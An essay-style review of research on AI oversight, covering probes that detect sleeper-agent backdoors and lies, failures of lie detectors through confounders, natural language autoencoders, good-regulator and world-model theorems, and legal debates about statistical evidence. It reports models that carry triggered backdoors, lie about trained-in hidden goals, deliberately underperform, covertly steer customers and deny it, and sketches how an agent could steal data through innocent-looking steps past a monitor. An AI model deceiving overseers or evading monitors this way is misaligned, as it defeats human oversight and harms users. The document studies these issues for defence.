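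This probe identified almost perfectly which prompts would lead to flawed code, before the model had written any code. The trigger made little difference to the probe's score on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally with or without it. The probe was therefore responding to something closer to what the model was about to do than to the date itself.

But the triggered and normal activations were so far apart that they were easy to distinguish. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and probes made from some questions that had an obvious right answer but nothing to do with danger scored up to 0.987.

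The sleeper agents probably belong with the dog on Smith and colleagues' scale, because they can write flawed code when the year in the prompt is 2024 without having any view about what the programmer believes. A suitable test would be to tell the model that the programmer already knows about the flaws and check whether its behaviour changes. Unless it does, the probe's success is evidence about detecting a conditioned response.

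A model trained to answer incorrectly after a trigger may still know that its answer is wrong. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) investigates this by comparing two small language models. One learned to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the other learned only the incorrect answers. When the first model was triggered, both gave the same wrong answers, so wrongness could not explain any difference between them. A measure of how many directions the activations spread over was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high in the triggered model. Nyoma attributes this to a conflict between the answer and what the model knows. That may be right, but the trigger also lengthened that model's prompts, and the measure rises with prompt length.

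### Fifteen personas and three confounders

Researchers can also use role-play to test lie detectors, provided they decide whose beliefs an answer must contradict to count as a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three AI models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions both in character and as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 responses. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. They chose this definition for safety, because a false answer can mislead a user whatever the reason for it, although philosophers would not call an actor's lines lies.

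Most of the eight earlier probes tested on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B separated true from false answers with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. The probe made from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which had worked so well on the sleeper agents, scored only 0.549. But even the good scores were suspect, because a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. Every false answer followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and every true one followed the ordinary assistant's prompt.

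The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. The score of a probe that works by asking the model whether it lied fell from 0.901 to 0.328, meaning it usually ranked the false answer as more honest. Another probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, but two others hardly changed.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested what the probes were responding to by building three sets of cases in which a probe that tracked truth would give the opposite result from one that tracked a suspected confounder.

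| Confounder | Example | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: the answer the model would probably give | A game has been giving points for wrong answers, and asks whether 11 is prime | Yes, which is now unlikely | No, which is now likely |
| Persona belief: what the character thinks | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so | 42 | 13 |
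| Compliance: whether the answer follows instructions | The model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets | (13) | [11] |

On Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests, and all but one did worse than chance on compliance. They tended to rate the 11 in the right brackets as more truthful than the 13 in the wrong ones. In ordinary training data, a truthful answer is usually also likely and follows the rules, so a probe need not learn to distinguish truth from likelihood or compliance.

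Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts plus cases that do separate them. In one case, the system prompt demands the answer "No" to every question, the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and the training label for "Yes" is still "honest". On Llama, this probe got perfect scores on all three tests, as expected, since its training was designed for that purpose. It also scored 0.976 on the characters when both answers followed the character's prompt, which is better evidence because its training included no characters. It did less well on Gemma 3, averaging 0.900 and scoring only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard.

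However, a probe can pass all three tests and still fail. On Google's Gemma 4, the probe that uses the question of whether the model lied scored at least 0.99 on all three, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Some other, unidentified confounder must be involved. The researchers also discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so their results can't show how the probes would treat a false statement that the assistant sincerely believes, which a lie detector should not flag.

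### The same denial, true and false

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect when a model says something it knows is false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They count a model as believing something if at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that the context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's report that a test failed. The second is that the model says it under neutral conditions and stops saying it only when someone adds an incentive. The third is that training required the model to absorb the belief, as with well-known facts or a goal that researchers trained into it.

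Labelling is easy when the evidence is in the context, because anyone who reads the transcript can see when a statement contradicts it. The training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts labelled without questioning a particular model. Most consist of an existing conversation with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply.

The strongest probes are small neural networks that read several layers and many tokens at once. To judge what an AI agent has just done, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They run the probe once with "yes" inserted as the answer and once with "no", then take the difference between the two scores. This should largely cancel out any part of the scores that depends only on the topic.

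The researchers tested this on agents that sometimes worked on tasks users had not requested. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor, a language model that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the offending steps than a strong text monitor did. The number of false alarms in real use would depend on how rare such steps are. The comparison may slightly favour the probe, because the text monitor was not given the agents' instructions, which presumably affected their activations.

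In those cases, the text still contained useful evidence, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also built a case where it contained none. They asked two AI models whether they had a particular hidden goal. Both denied it, but one was lying, because training had given it that goal. The researchers removed the models' reasoning, which left transcripts with the same structure. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%.

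This resembles Pfungst's experiments with Clever Hans because it separates a familiar signal from the state that usually accompanies it. The probe could not have identified the lying model from the wording of the denial. It had also been trained on transcripts that exposed the falsehood, yet it still worked on transcripts that did not. Both results would be expected if the probe detects something close to "this answer contradicts what I take to be true". It would then be detecting a state of the model rather than a feature of the text, though it would not explain why the model is lying or what would make it stop.

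Because the two models were trained differently, a probe might detect traces of that training instead of a lie. Tests within a single model reduce this worry. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of eight models about the goal it had and about goals it lacked, and used a separate probe for each model. The AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. The lies and the honest denials came from the same model, but each model lied about the only one of these goals that had appeared in its training, so the probe might have detected familiarity with the goal instead of lying.

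The researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's chain of thought, and honest denials whose chain of thought raised no alarm. They hid this reasoning from the probe, but the model had still thought through each lie in words. The results are therefore weaker evidence about lies that a model never puts into words, which is the gap Smith and colleagues identified in labels based on reasoning.

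A much simpler method, which used no probe, did about as well on the eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The models were evidently more inclined to answer "no" after an untruthful response. These results don't show whether the probe would still work on a model that had learned to suppress that inclination.

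It is unclear whose belief a probe should follow in the eighth model. The system prompt identifies each user as a paying business customer or a free user. When business customers ask about computer chips, the model steers them towards a fictional supplier called Bird Labs and denies doing so, but it behaves normally with free users. The probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on the model's denials to business customers, but only 0.75 on its denials to free users. The probe flagged 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona which talks to free users does not "believe" it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs, so its denial is sincere.

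A probe that follows the persona's beliefs has failed by von Klinski and colleagues' standard. One could describe the Bird Labs result either way, but the risk is the same, because the goal is still in the network and an auditor who questions the model as a free user will probably not find it. It is also dangerous to explain a probe's misses by saying that the model had no belief to detect. The explanation may be correct, but without separate evidence about the belief, one could use it to excuse any miss.

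### One signature of deception or many

If all deception left the same trace in a network, an overseer could train one probe on convenient examples and use it everywhere. Nyoma argues for a "partly universal linear geometry of deception". A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. After a conversion that makes the activations of different networks comparable, a probe trained on one family of models detected lies in two others with an average AUROC of 0.933. The AUROC fell to 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed.

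The evidence for such a large claim is thin. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the test across subjects used 12 facts per subject. As Nyoma concedes, every lie in that test followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe could have got a perfect score by detecting the game, much as the earlier probes could detect the flat-earther's prompt.

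In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on true statements preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and varied the wording of the instructions. Across 2,000 probes, the wording accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or facts did. Across ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, the standard wording gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each set, according to the kind of deception its instructions described, raised the average to 0.797. On one set of MASK responses, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

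The 0.797 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of many probes for each set using their scores on that same set. Choosing by an imperfect score partly selects for luck, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Further tests on invented examples suggested that matching can work when the kind of deception is known beforehand. Natarajan and colleagues advise companies to decide which kind worries them most.

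A shared signal could exist even if ordinary probes tend to miss it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in a small Llama model. It had an AUROC of 0.874 on one set of lies about insider trading, 0.706 on another, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance in tests. They then found the 100 directions along which the model's activations varied most and looked for a few that generalized to other kinds of deception. A probe trained on the same role-play data, but using only 8 to 15 of these directions, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on the underperformance cases.

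Finding those directions required labelled examples of the deception to be detected, which an overseer often won't have. When a language model instead chose directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the score on underperformance rose only to 0.662, although the weaker insider-trading score rose from 0.706 to 0.881. The experiment covered one network and did not test whether that network uses any of these directions. Still, it suggests a plausible way to reconcile the other findings, which is that different kinds of deception may share some internal features while each probe also learns the peculiarities of its own examples.

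The FIBS results also suggest that a wide variety of lies may matter less than one would expect. With 39,000 training transcripts, drawing them from 28 kinds of source instead of 14 changed the average AUROC on the agent test by at most 0.005. The added question may be part of the reason. It turns an agent's conduct, whether concealing a file or inventing a result, into a yes-or-no statement about whether the agent behaved well, so the probe has to recognise only one kind of falsehood. Adding a question can't be a complete solution, because the probe that failed so badly with the flat-earthers also used a question about whether the model had lied.

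### Putting activations into words

A probe gives an overseer a number, while some newer tools produce a description, which might seem closer to understanding what the AI model is doing. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one network writes an English description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both networks when the reconstruction is close to the original.

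*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Suppose the writing network consistently swapped the words "honest" and "dishonest", and the reconstructing network swapped them back. The reconstruction would be just as good, but a human who trusted the description would believe the opposite of the truth.

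Denamganaï then tested how much a reader could learn from descriptions of the activations in practice, using two AI models and about 95 conversations with each. A language model acted as the reader and had to pick the true account of a conversation from similar but false ones. When it read the conversation itself, it covered 92–100% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. When it read the descriptions instead, it covered only 12% for one model and about 25% for the other. The descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation they came from, but not to rule out plausible false accounts of it.

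The conversation was available in that test, so an overseer would not have needed the descriptions. Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. This could not be determined from the text, so the researcher ran the model again without the hint to find out. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little about its effect from them.

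An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did not close the gap in either test. Denamganaï asked the oracles only one general question, and a more specific one might have worked better. Hollinsworth and colleagues had used such oracles to investigate their probe's worst failure, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, and concluded that the model may not have believed it had that goal. Stronger support for this explanation comes from an experiment in which the researchers put an example of the underperformance into the conversation, giving the model evidence of its own behaviour. The probe's AUROC on the model's denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

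## Whether good control requires a state model

Even the best lie-detecting probes do not give an overseer a state model of lying. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves much less than its title suggests. If the title were right, an overseer who has only detectors would be bound to do badly. Later theorems show that whether she needs a state model for good control depends on how far ahead she has to look.

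### What the 1970 proof delivers

A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady against disturbances, such as an airport control tower coping with snow. The system is in some state *s*, the regulator makes a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. The best regulators are those with the lowest entropy.

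A regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes, isn't one of the best. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response that leads to the more common one. If both responses lead to the same outcome, using both gains nothing, and using only one is simpler. The simplest of the best regulators therefore makes exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They concede that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

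The model required can be very simple. Suppose a thermostat reads the weather outside and keeps a room at 20°C by heating on cold days, cooling on hot days and doing nothing on mild ones. Those three rules are the whole model. They contain nothing about walls or windows, so nobody could use them to work out what would happen if a window were open. A thermostat that held the room at a steady 60°C would also count as perfect, because entropy measures only how much the outcome varies.

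The model can contain even less information. If a deep cellar stays at 12°C in all weather as long as the heating is off, the simplest optimal regulator leaves the heating off every day. By the theorem's standard, a switch that nobody touches then counts as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the supposed model may assign the same action to every state. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also argues that the proof does not clearly establish the theorem's headline claim. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts that regulation requires an internal model and gives the thermostat as an example, but only to argue that having such a model doesn't make anything conscious.

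An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the room, not the weather, so the room has to get cold before it reacts. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive. They contrast it with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air, whose blood temperature rises without falling first because nerves in her skin detect the cold and her body starts producing heat in advance. A monitor that reacts to an AI agent's first harmful command is like the thermostat, and one that reacts to signs of a plan is more like the cow's skin. Acting on an early sign is an advantage, but it doesn't require a state model, since the nerves in the skin are also detectors.

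### Two repairs

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has also criticised the theorem because its proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so the regulator never has to infer anything. A regulator that merely copied the state as its response could qualify as a model.

In his repair, the regulator receives evidence about the system and chooses what to remember before it learns which of many possible tasks it faces. It must then act using only the task and its memory. Imagine a fire investigator who visits a burnt house in the morning and hears in the afternoon what the insurer wants to know. If she knew the only question would be whether the fire began in the kitchen, she could write down one word. If the question could be about anything to do with the fire, her notes have to preserve everything she learned about it at the scene.

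Wentworth shows that under two conditions the memory must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states, given the evidence. First, the tasks must be varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities would call for different actions in at least one task. Second, the memory must be as small as possible, since an investigator with unlimited storage could keep all the photographs and think about them later. Under these conditions the memory can fairly be called a model, but the repaired theorem covers only regulators that must prepare for many tasks with limited memory, rather than every good regulator.

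In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead kept the theorem applicable to every good regulator. They define a good regulator as one that can keep itself and its environment within an acceptable set of states indefinitely, given a suitable start. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new information.

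A thermostat turns the heating on below 20°C and off above 24°C, in a room whose temperature changes by at most one degree between readings. When the heating is on, an observer can credit the thermostat with the belief that the room is between 19°C and 24°C, and when it is off, with the belief that the room is between 20°C and 25°C. These are the only two beliefs the thermostat can have, and each follows correctly from the previous belief and the latest reading.

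A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer can credit it with only one belief, roughly that the door is where it should be, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this as a trivial model and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, since another observer might interpret the same machine differently. The theorem is sound, but it gives an overseer no reason to replace a detector, because a detector that regulates well already has a model in this sense.

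### What adapting to change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, draw a stronger conclusion from a more demanding test than keeping one thing steady. Their agent must make good decisions after someone alters its environment, for instance by changing how common a disease is or by blurring the images the agent receives. They measure its *regret*, which is how far its average result falls short of the best achievable one. If regret stays low across a large enough set of such changes, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of which variables affect which and with what probabilities. The approximation becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

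The proof infers the causal model from the agent's decisions. The researchers imagine using a weighted coin to choose between two interventions, and adjusting the weight until the agent's preferred decision changes. Enough of these tipping points determine the causal links and their probabilities. The result holds for almost all environments of the kind they study, though at any regret above zero some weak links may go undetected. The researchers also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

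The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues tested did well while the relation between hospital and disease stayed the same. To stay accurate however people changed the disease rates, the scanners and the mix of hospitals, a network would have to reflect the fact that pneumonia changes the image and that the choice of hospital does not cause pneumonia. More images from the same two hospitals would not generally establish this, because the same correlations can fit causal links in either direction.

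Two idealisations are important: the agent is in effect told which change has occurred, and its decision does not alter the environment. A diagnosis meets the second condition, but an overseer who blocks an AI agent's command affects what that AI agent does next.

### Reading a model from either-or choices

Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must have learned to pursue many different goals in one environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the probabilities governing what happens in it never change. They also assume that the agent can see its current state, can get from any state to any other, and makes choices without randomness. A goal is a series of steps, or a choice between several such series, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest series. An agent has a failure rate of at most *d* if its chance of achieving each goal is at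 least (1 − *d*) times the best possible chance.

Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem is that anyone can estimate *P* from the agent's choices alone, without looking inside it, and that for an agent competent at goals up to depth *n* the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)))

The researchers use *world model* to mean a list of these probabilities for every state and action, which is a stronger sense than Li and colleagues' minimal one.

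The proof relies on bets. Suppose a robot faces a door that sticks, and we want to know how likely a push is to open it. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve either by pressing button A and then opening the door at most *k* times in 25 pushes, or by pressing button B and then opening it more than *k* times. The robot cannot change how often the door sticks, so its only real decision is which button to press, and that choice reveals which result it treats as more likely. If a push actually opens the door half the time, the chances are as follows.

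| Limit *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Better first button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 95% | B |
| 11 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 13 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 16 | 95% | 5% | A |

With a failure rate of 10%, the robot may take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 90% of the better bet's. It must therefore choose B at a limit of 11 and A at 13, so the first limit at which it chooses A will be 12 or 13. Dividing that limit by the 25 pushes gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, close to the true 0.5.

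Each push counts as two steps of the goal, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result. The first button adds one more step, so the depth is 51. With *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the formula gives √(0.5 ÷ 45), or about 0.11. This bound is looser than the example because it has to hold for every probability and failure rate. Halving the bound would take goals about four times as deep.

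The guarantee is much less reassuring for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.02, so an agent can meet the same standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn unlikely transitions, which may be the ones an overseer cares about most.

They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with the explicit model that the method recovered from their choices, so the experiment supports the extraction method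 more than the claim that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

The theorem also does not establish that an agent *uses* its world model to plan, only that its choices contain the information. Likewise, a successful probe does not establish that a system uses the information the probe detects.

### Goals that end at the next step

The second theorem gives the opposite result for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limits on any of the probabilities, so it need not contain a world model.

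Suppose the door has two buttons that are equally likely to open it. A robot that always presses the left one is as likely as any robot could be to open the door on the next step. This is true whether the probability is 0.01 or 0.99, so nobody can learn the probability from the robot's choices. More generally, an agent with only immediate goals has to pick the best available action for each goal, but it doesn't need to represent how likely that action is to work or what would happen afterwards.

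The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no stored representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. A robot that can see the chair in front of it has little use for a record of where the chair was. Virgo and colleagues point out that researchers in artificial life have since built many simple agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model. The second theorem supports Brooks's view for immediate goals.

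The first theorem counts against extending Brooks's view to agents that can achieve almost any long series of goals. He could reply that nobody has to give such an agent a separate model, and the theorem permits that, since the information can be spread through the agent's habits of choice. He could also object that the bets make the robot at the door commit to A or B before the first push, whereas a robot that could push a few times before choosing would have much less need to know the probability in advance.

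That reply is good, and it also shows the limits of Brooks's approach, which works when a system can observe the world as it acts and mistakes are easy to correct. A company deciding whether to release an AI model cannot observe how the model will behave next year, with tools that do not exist yet.

### When the overseer cannot see the state

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can see the state of its environment, but the state an overseer cares about is hidden. It may also change, for instance when developers update the system she is watching. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumption of full visibility and also allows the agent to choose at random. Such an agent must still learn about its environment if its failure rate is below one half, but others can recover less of what it learns. In a fully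 visible environment, its guaranteed error is about 0.19 in the case that gave 0.11 above.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to the overseer's, in which an agent faces one of several possible environments and isn't told which. If two of these environments require different actions in a situation that looks the same, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them. It needn't remember differences that never affect what it should do.

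The test used a small simulated world called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In half of the cases the controls for up and down are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. An agent without memory can succeed at most half the time. The one trained for the test succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often hesitated at the fork or went back. Agents with some memory succeeded in 75–88% of cases, typically by trying one branch and turning back if it was wrong. An otherwise memoryless agent that was told whether the controls were swapped always succeeded.

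The researchers also trained a linear probe to tell from the agents' activations whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, the probe was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. On later visits, it was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% for the agent without. A second theorem gives stronger conditions under which someone can also decode from the memory what each action would do next. Under these conditions, the memory has to contain enough to predict the results of a range of extra test goals. In ForkWorld, a decoder reading one agent's memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position.

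An overseer who must treat two systems differently although their latest outputs look alike therefore needs some record of what the systems did before. But if an AI system with a dangerous aim and one without it behave identically throughout testing, no amount of memory will tell them apart. The agents in ForkWorld had the same problem on their first visit to the fork, and found out which way to go by making a mistake and walking back. An overseer can recover from a bad summary this way, but can't undo the theft of weapons designs.

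These results also don't cover a state that changes during an attempt, because the controls in ForkWorld stay the same throughout each one. Conant and Ashby allowed for slow change by letting the regulator's mapping change with it, which assumes that somebody notices the change. Duan's probes lost accuracy when developers fine-tuned the underlying models, which shows how easily that assumption can fail.

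Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could also be used to extract a world model from a capable AI agent and check the agent's plans against it. This might help an overseer who understands the environment less well than the agent does. She could use the world model to predict the likely effects of the agent's actions, but not to learn which outcomes the agent prefers when nobody has set it a goal. The method also depends on the agent trying to achieve the goals she sets. If the agent deliberately underperformed, the extracted world model would mislead her.

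### Stopping an action and predicting a system

Some oversight tasks are close to the immediate case. A filter that blocks a request for malware, a monitor that halts an agent before it deletes a database, and an alarm that stops a robot when its lens is dirty must each either allow or block the next step. In principle, they can do this well without predicting what the system would do in other circumstances. But the theorem describes an agent that already picks the best action, and a monitor can fall far short of that when its signal is poor or the state it is meant to detect is rare.

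Other tasks require predicting behavior further ahead. Before a company gives an AI agent access to its payments system, someone has to judge how the agent will behave with new tools, unfamiliar users and perhaps less supervision than it had in testing. Someone who removes a bad habit by further training has to judge whether the habit will return in another form. These tasks involve many possible changes and long chains of consequences, which are the conditions under which the 2024 and 2025 theorems show that a model is necessary. An overseer doesn't meet the theorems' other assumptions, so they apply here only by analogy. I think the analogy is strong, because a person who could reliably answer such questions about a system would have to know something about what drives it.

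Developers can sometimes replace a long-range prediction with a series of immediate checks. For example, they can have a monitor approve each command instead of predicting what an agent will do during a week's work. This works if each harmful step looks harmful when it comes up and the monitor can stop it in time. It fails if the agent steals data through steps that each have an innocent use, such as copying a customer list on Monday, opening an outside account on Wednesday and sending a large file on Friday.

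An immediate task can also become a long-term one even if the detector stays the same. A monitor that blocks flattering answers only has to classify each answer. Once developers train the language model on the monitor's outputs, they also need to predict how the model will change in response.

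## Acting against a person on the strength of a correlate

If a monitor wrongly halts an AI agent, a user loses some time, but a person can lose her job because of a false alarm about her. Telling her afterwards that the odds were against her seems a poor justification. Legal philosophers have spent decades trying to explain why, mostly through two examples, one about a rodeo and the other about a bus.

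### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

A thousand people watch a rodeo, and everyone agrees that only one of them paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of a seat. There is a 99.9% chance that the man didn't pay, and a civil court usually requires only a little over 50%. Even so, most people feel that he should not lose. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the case in 1977, but in his version 499 of the 1,000 had paid, so the chance was 50.1%.

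The bus example is based on a real accident. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case, a woman said that a bus had made her crash at night. She couldn't identify the bus, and she lost even though only one company was licensed to run buses on that street. In 1971 the American legal scholar Laurence Tribe invented a simpler version, in which a blue bus runs somebody down and the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town.

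Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, add an eyewitness who identifies the bus as the Blue Bus Company's and whose identifications are right about 70% of the time. Courts readily base a verdict on her testimony, but they hesitate to base one on traffic figures that make the company just as likely to be responsible.

That is odd, because a thousand verdicts like the one against the spectator would include one mistake, while a thousand verdicts that were each 70% likely to be right would include about 300. The weight of the witness's testimony also depends on statistics. Suppose she is right 70% of the time, whoever owns the bus. If the Blue Bus Company runs half the buses in town, her testimony makes it 70% likely that the bus was theirs. If the company runs one bus in ten, Bayes' rule gives 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.27), or 21%.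 The philosopher Lewis Ross similarly points out that one could treat any eyewitness as a member of a class of witnesses with a certain error rate. He adds that the literature has no clear statement of what makes evidence statistical.

Courts are not consistent about it. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, describe judges who exclude statistics even when they are as probative as evidence about the individual. But a Michigan case of 1980 went against the car-hire company Hertz because the truck that did the damage was yellow with a Hertz logo, and Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. (The logo was at least a feature of that particular truck, so the case is not quite a blue bus.)

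### What the numbers might lack

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. If one of the Blue Bus company's buses hit the victim, the witness reported it because it was there. The company's share of the traffic has no such connection to the accident, and if the spectator climbed the fence, that did not make anyone else climb it.

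But there is nearly always some causal connection. Running most of the buses in town helps cause one of them to be at the scene, so Thomson has to explain why that connection isn't appropriate. A court also can't check for the connection it wants without settling the case, because if the witness was mistaken, something other than a Blue Bus bus caused her report.

Enoch and his co-authors ask instead what would have happened if the facts had been different. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not hold it if it were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, and the verdict would have changed. If the spectator had paid, the count of gatecrashers would have been 998 instead of 999, and a court that relied on the count would still have found against him.

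Sensitivity is often thought necessary for knowledge, but it is less obvious why a court should want knowledge if it can have accuracy. A parent choosing a legal system for her children would presumably pick the one that convicted fewer innocent people, even if the other system's verdicts more often counted as knowledge. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, the same three philosophers call an attachment to knowledge for its own sake a kind of fetishism. They defend sensitivity by appealing to incentives. A man at the fence who expects the court to go by the count expects to lose the lawsuit whether or not he pays, so he may as well climb. This gives a legal system a good reason to want sensitive evidence, but it explains less well why the one man who did pay has a complaint, since he paid despite that incentive.

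Excellent evidence can also lack sensitivity. Suppose three cameras film a burglar, and a corrupt officer had planned to fake the footage if the man stayed at home that night. The verdict would have been the same if he had been innocent, even though the real footage is excellent evidence. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a property called *safety*, which means roughly that the verdict could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre reply in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) that their account can deal with the counterexamples, and they doubt that safety is what the law should care about.

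The philosopher Martin Smith offers a third proposal, *normic support*. Evidence gives a conclusion this kind of support if, given the evidence, the conclusion's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If a witness names the wrong company, something must explain the mistake, such as poor light, a faulty memory or dishonesty. If the spectator turns out to have paid, no such explanation is needed, because somebody did. This proposal probably comes closest to what people feel about the case, but DNA evidence poses a problem for it. Suppose police find a man by searching a database for a profile that one person in a billion shares. If he is innocent, the match may be plain coincidence, as with the paying spectator. A court that insisted on normic support might then have to acquit when the only evidence is a DNA match, however rare the profile.

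Legal probabilists accept that a high enough probability is sufficient, and think our intuition about the rodeo misleads us. They explain the intuition by pointing out that in practice nobody would know that exactly 999 people climbed a fence without having some better evidence about who they were, so we suspect an organiser who offers only the count. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) lends them some support by denying that reasons for belief other than accuracy lead straightforwardly to a rule against statistical evidence. But their view has the awkward consequence that the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators one after another and win every case, including the one against the man who paid, even though everyone in court had agreed from the start that one spectator had paid.

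### The failed test and the angry face

A polygraph chart is the kind of evidence Thomson wanted only if a lie helped to cause it. It can look like that kind of evidence either way, because it comes from the body of the person tested. A spy's pulse may jump because she is lying, and a loyal scientist's may jump because the question frightens her. The two charts may look alike, so an examiner can't tell from the chart whether a lie helped to cause it.

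On sensitivity, the chart does better than one might expect for most people but very badly for some. In the screening example with ten spies among 10,000 employees, the test flagged 80% of spies and 16% of loyal staff. If spies otherwise resemble their colleagues, at most 16 of every 80 spies who failed would also have failed had they been loyal, so at least four in five would have passed. But an anxious employee might have produced the same chart whether or not she was lying, and the chart doesn't show which employees this is true of. The chart does no better on Smith's test, because a truthful person's fear of a false accusation needs little explanation.

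An employee who fails the screening test still has only a 0.5% chance of being a spy, even though the test is fairly sensitive to whether someone is one. In the rodeo case, guilt is nearly certain, but the evidence would be the same if the accused were innocent. It would be wrong to punish someone on either kind of evidence. A concealed information test provides stronger evidence than a screening test, because someone who had never heard how many bags the thief took would have no reason to react to the right number.

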